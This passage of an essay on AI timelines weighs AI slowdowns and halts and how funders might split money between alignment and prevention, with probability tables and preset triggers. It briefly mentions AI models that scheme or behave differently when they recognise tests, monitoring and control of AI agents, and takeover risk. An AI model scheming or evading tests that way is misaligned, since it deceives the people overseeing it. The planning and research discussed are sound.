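Progress after a halt could be faster than if there had been no halt. If the 70/25/5 rule collapsed, a company could move all its chips to capabilities research, twenty times as many as it had used the day before. A complete ban on training has a similar weakness, because companies could spend the halt preparing training data, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

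In reply, the AI Futures Project proposes that an international agreement include "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could expect to keep its stock of chips for a sprint if the agreement failed. It thinks the danger is smaller for a purely American slowdown, because that could last only about a year before China caught up. Fithian and Holliday propose a halt that also stops the production of training chips, which would leave less spare capacity.

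#### Starting too early or too late

A slowdown that starts now would mostly delay automated coding and add less time to the more dangerous period after it. It could also reduce the American lead. In August, the AI Futures Project's team disagreed about whether to start one right away. Some members thought doing so was clearly good on balance, and others thought it was neutral or slightly good. All of them wanted to slow down sharply by the time of the Automated Coder and to try out moderate limits immediately.

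The team's reasons for an early start were mainly political. A government that plans to wait for a milestone may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when something worse happens. An early, mild slowdown also sets a precedent and gives officials practice. These reasons became stronger in November, when the team moved its forecasts earlier, because governments may now have no time for a trial run between deciding to act and facing the danger.

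### Evidence that should change a reader's mind

Some evidence changes the value of a halt, some changes the chance of getting one, and a few events would change both.

| New evidence | Value of a halt | Chance of getting one |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators publish detailed evidence that AI has doubled the pace of progress at several companies | Rises | Falls because less time remains, unless the news also alarms politicians |
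| The acceleration at Anthropic fades during 2027 | Falls | Rises because more time remains, unless people dismiss later warnings |
| Outsiders confirm that a very capable model behaves well in tests it can't recognise as tests | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Congress makes better security a condition of further training | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Beijing offers to let inspectors into its largest data centres if Washington does the same | Hardly changes | Rises sharply |
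| A serious AI accident leads to no binding law within a few months | Rises if the accident revealed a new danger | Falls sharply |
| Thieves copy the weights of the most capable American model | Falls for a halt in the US alone | Falls, because more countries would have to join |

Another forecast based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, or another poll in which most Americans say AI is moving too fast, would add little to the evidence readers already have. A recorded vote in which Republican senators back a limit on training would be more informative, because they are among the people whose refusal now makes a halt infeasible.

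## Dividing effort and deciding when to change the division

A funder or organisation has to decide how to divide its effort between alignment and prevention, and how to divide it between projects that produce results soon and projects that take years. The November forecasts affect both decisions, but in the example below they affect the second more.

### Planning for more than the likeliest deadline

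Planning backwards from the most likely deadline is risky, because even that deadline may be unlikely. In the earlier four-band example, SAR is most likely to arrive one to three years from now, but the chance of that is only 32%, so a plan that works only in that band would fail about two times in three.

Effort should instead follow the probability of each deadline multiplied by the difference that effort makes if the deadline falls there. If band i has probability pᵢ, and a project raises the chance of a good outcome by gᵢ points in that band, the project's expected gain is

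p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃ + p₄g₄

Suppose one project adds 2 points if SAR arrives in one to three years and nothing otherwise. Another adds 1 point if SAR is more than a year away. The first has an expected value of 0.32 × 2 = 0.64 points and the second 0.77 × 1 = 0.77 points, so the second is worth more even though it is only half as useful in the most likely period, one to three years.

Toby Ord makes the same point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, using a forecast Kokotajlo made before the November revisions. The forecast implied a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the next term would be unprepared in nearly two-thirds of cases. Ord also warns politicians against choosing whichever date suits them or waiting for experts to agree, because the uncertainty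 will probably last until transformative AI is about to arrive.

### Forethought's estimate of leverage

Forecasters have focused much more on the probabilities than on the g terms, which Forethought calls leverage. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

There are several reasons to favour the earliest date when dividing effort. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the risk of takeover is higher, so there is more risk to reduce. Many people who worry about AI risk work at or with today's leading companies, so those companies are more likely to use their ideas.

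Longer timelines give funding and staff more time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. Researchers would also understand the problem better by then. If AI progress were slower as well, funders might have years in which to pay for trustworthy AI systems that can do research at a human level, which could absorb far more money than hiring people can.

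Forethought then adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better, a point it thinks people have neglected. Its two estimators, Mia and Will, each judged how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities. Mia's probabilities follow.

| Chance of, given no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
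| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Forethought gives 0.14 for 2045, although the figures multiply to 0.16. The middle date does best because one danger falls as AI arrives later and the other rises. Mia thinks a coup in a dominant US is more likely if AI arrives suddenly (22% for 2027 and 7% for 2045), while the chance that China dominates rises from 10% to 50% between the same dates.

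Will's products are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, about a quarter as large, but the highest is also for 2035. A future without takeover is worth 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 by Mia's figures and 1.5 times as much by Will's. Cutting takeover risk by 1 point before a 2035 deadline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points before a 2027 deadline.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet that test and should focus on the early date. It thinks funders should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is little time to train people.

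Forethought has little confidence in these numbers. It calls the work a rough research note and several inputs "illegible guesses", and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first.

The adjustment is also small compared with the change in probabilities. In the four-band example, METR's assessment raised the chance of SAR within a year from 9% to 23%, a factor of 2.6. However, the end of 2027 was nearly two years away when Forethought published its note and is now about thirteen months away. Forethought found that work against takeover has the most leverage when the deadline is two to ten years away, but this finding provides little evidence about a deadline within one year.

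### The case for concentrating on short timelines

A group that prepares for SAR in 2027 can make new plans if it doesn't arrive, but a group that prepares for 2035 will have no time to do so if SAR comes in 2027. On this argument, people should do short-term work now and long-term work later if SAR hasn't arrived. Short-term work also deals with models, companies and officials that people already know, and much of it stays useful if SAR comes late.

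The argument is weaker for projects that take years no matter how many people work on them. Nobody can train a generation of researchers or build an AI safety community in China during the final year, so postponing such work risks leaving it unfinished.

Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact. He sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. But his median date is 2038, and his milestone is harder to reach than SAR. In the four-band example, the chance that SAR takes more than five years is only about 33%, so a five-year project has to be about three times as good as one that has its effect immediately. Some projects are that good, such as Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities and which more than 10,000 people have joined.

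The choice also depends on how bad short timelines look. Someone who thinks people could survive a 2027 deadline with more preparation will want to prepare for it, but someone who thinks that deadline is almost hopeless may do more good by working on longer timelines, where extra work is more likely to change the outcome.

In an interview with Wiblin, Ord agrees that short-term work is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He would have different people specialise in different deadlines. This suits individuals, who can't do four kinds of work at once, but somebody still has to check that the specialists together cover the whole range of deadlines, and funders are best placed to do that.

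### Which projects fit which deadline

The table uses the lead times given earlier. A project in the "drop" column for a band would do little if the deadline fell in that band, but it may still be worth funding because it could help if the deadline fell in another.

| If SAR arrives in | Alignment work that can finish | Prevention work that can finish | Drop | Start now because it also pays off later |
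|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | Monitoring and control of AI agents, fixes for failures with good benchmarks | Company pauses, basic checks at declared data centres, an emergency law after a crisis | Doctorates, books, conceptual research, a treaty that needs many countries | Draft laws, trial inspections, better security |
| 1–3 years | A first automated researcher that isn't successfully scheming | A US law that can stop a training run, a chip registry, early workload checks | Outreach to school pupils, support for junior politicians, limits built into new chips | Training for inspectors, contacts with Chinese researchers |
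| 3–6 years | Evidence that a method works for superintelligence, on the middle estimate | Tested workload checks, many inference-only chips, a US–China agreement if talks go quickly | Tools that fit only today's models, campaigns that depend on current officials | New research groups that don't share the usual assumptions |
| Over 6 years | Some of the conceptual steps that have to happen in sequence | A US–China agreement on the middle estimate, then a wider treaty | Plans that assume today's leading companies will stay ahead | Student outreach, support for junior politicians, new research fields |

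Forethought gives outreach to students and support for junior politicians as examples of work that loses much of its value if AI research is automated by 2027. It thinks detailed plans for using existing safety techniques gain the most value if automation comes early.

The last column is the best place to start for someone unsure about the deadline. A well-drafted emergency law, for example, could help after an accident next spring or under a new president in 2029.

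### A funder with 100 units

A hypothetical funder has 100 units of money and rates, from 0 to 4, how much a little extra money would help each strategy in each band. The ratings measure what new money can add, which may differ from what each strategy loses when the deadline moves. They are invented but roughly follow the lead times. Alignment gets its highest rating at three to six years, and prevention gets its highest at one to three.

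If every doubling of the money in a category adds the same benefit, the best division gives each category a share proportional to its probability times its rating:

units = 100 × (probability × rating) ÷ (sum of all eight products)

For alignment work aimed at one to three years, the current product is 32 × 3 = 96. The eight products add up to 500, so this work gets about 19 units. The table uses the SAR probabilities for the two strategies, both before METR's assessment and now.

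| SAR arrives in | Probability | Alignment rating | Prevention rating | Alignment units | Prevention units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 9% → 23% | 1 | 2 | 2 → 5 | 3 → 9 |
| 1–3 years | 30% → 32% | 3 | 4 | 17 → 19 | 23 → 26 |
| 3–6 years | 24% → 18% | 4 | 3 | 19 → 14 | 14 → 11 |
| Over 6 years | 37% → 27% | 2 | 1 | 14 → 11 | 7 → 5 |
| Total (rounded) | | | | 52 → 49 | 48 → 51 |

After the November news, only 3 units move from alignment to prevention, while about 13 move from projects for deadlines more than three years away to projects for earlier ones. The news therefore affects which alignment and prevention projects the funder should support much more than the balance between the two strategies.

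Whether a shorter timeline favours prevention depends on how feasible the funder thinks a quick halt is. If the funder thinks nobody can arrange a halt within a year and lowers prevention's first rating from 2 to 0, the division is 54 to 46 in alignment's favour both before and after the news. If the funder instead raises that rating to 4, the division is even before the news and 55 to 45 in prevention's favour after it.

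The formula works badly for small amounts. Five units may be too few to finish any alignment project within a year, in which case the funder should find a partner or put the money elsewhere. Forethought expects that if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, the AI safety community won't have spent most of its money effectively. A funder who can't find good short-term projects should save the money instead of lowering standards.

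### Triggers set in advance

After adjusting to the November news, the funder needs a rule for when to change the division again. A useful rule sets a clear threshold, names someone outside the companies to judge whether events have met it, and specifies a shift the funder has already agreed to make.

Anthropic's threshold shows why the wording of a commitment matters. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but a funder who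 had promised to act "when Anthropic crosses its threshold" wouldn't know whether to act in November, or whether to have acted in July, when METR thinks the company's models may already have crossed its early-warning line.

The thresholds below are illustrative, and each shift starts from the present division.

| Event | Threshold | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI research accelerates | Outside evaluators put one company's pace at more than 1.5 times the old rate even at the low end of their range, or give central estimates of at least 2 for two companies | 10 units from projects for deadlines over three years away to projects that finish within one |
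| An alignment method holds up on stronger models | Outsiders apply the same method to two successively stronger models, and it closes at least 80% of the gap on new tests | 10 units from prevention to alignment, mostly to check the method further and get other companies to use it |
| A binding law | A US law in force lets an official stop a training run and funds enforcement | 10 units within prevention, from campaigning to inspection |
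| A verified pause | Inspectors confirm that all leading US companies have stopped frontier training for 90 days and can't restart on their own authority | 15 units from campaigning and emergency work to slower alignment research |

METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, doesn't meet the first threshold. Requiring a high lower limit or a second company guards against a result that depends on how evaluators read the data. METR says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. If two later assessments put the pace below 1.3, the 10 units should go back.

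A perplexity score might give earlier warning, since OpenAI has published its own and, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, called on others to do the same. But the funder would have to wait for comparable scores from several companies, and these still wouldn't capture gains from better reasoning.

The alignment trigger should use models much further apart in ability than the pair in Anthropic's August study. A reasonable minimum would be a gap of 10 points on Epoch AI's index between successive models. If a promising method fails on a stronger model, 10 units of effort should move towards prevention, because a halt has become more valuable.

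A law that only requires risk reports shouldn't count. Mowshowitz doubts that such reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. A federal law could even be a setback if it cancelled stricter state laws without giving anyone the power to stop training. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. If Congress passes a law that doesn't give anyone the power to stop training, or that removes this liability, the funder should keep paying for campaigns.

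None of the company pauses of 2026 meets the last threshold. If a future pause does, its expected length should determine which alignment projects get funded, since a one-year pause is too short for a five-year project.

The funder should also fix a date, perhaps every six months, for calculating the division again even if nothing has met a threshold.

### Common errors and their signs

A funder who changes the plan with every new forecast changes it too often. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts about every quarter and has reversed direction before. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, Lifland moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. Funders who follow each revision have to cancel grants and find new projects.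 If a fifth of the money is lost each time it moves, the 13-unit shift wastes 2.6 units, and reversing it wastes almost as much again.

How much a funder should change its plans also depends on what it expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its safety document for Opus 5.5. A funder that believed that estimate had much less reason to change plans in November than one that shared Greenblatt's expectation.

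Another error is to count one piece of evidence several times because several forecasters repeat it. The sign is a probability that keeps rising although nobody has measured anything new. In the four-band example, the rise from 9% to 23% is what follows from evidence three times as likely if SAR is within a year as if it isn't:

- odds before: 9 ÷ 91 = 0.10
- odds after: 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, a probability of 23%

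A reader who then treats the AI Futures Project's forecast as separate evidence of the same strength multiplies the odds by three again and gets 47%. Counting Cotra's reaction as a third piece gives 73%. All three depend heavily on METR's work at Anthropic, so 23% is closer to the right answer. Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google and are much more independent, so they deserve more attention than another forecaster's response to METR.

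People can't change fields as easily as money can be redirected. Some plans overlook this, for example by relying on a treaty lawyer to do useful work on AI monitoring next month, or by listing the same few experts under several projects. If a researcher needs six months to learn a new field and the deadline is a year away, only half the year is left for useful work, so the move is worthwhile only if the researcher will be more than twice as productive in the new job as in the old one. With three years left, the researcher needs to be only a little over 1.2 times as productive. When a deadline moves closer, a funder should therefore redirect new grants and new hires first, and leave most specialists where they are.

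The last error is to have no plan for a later deadline. An organisation makes this error if it will run out of money at the end of 2027, as does a campaign whose public message depends on disaster striking by then. In the four-band example, SAR has a 77% chance of being more than a year away and a 45% chance of being more than three years away. After the November revision, the funder in the example still puts about 41 of the 100 units into work for deadlines more than three years away.
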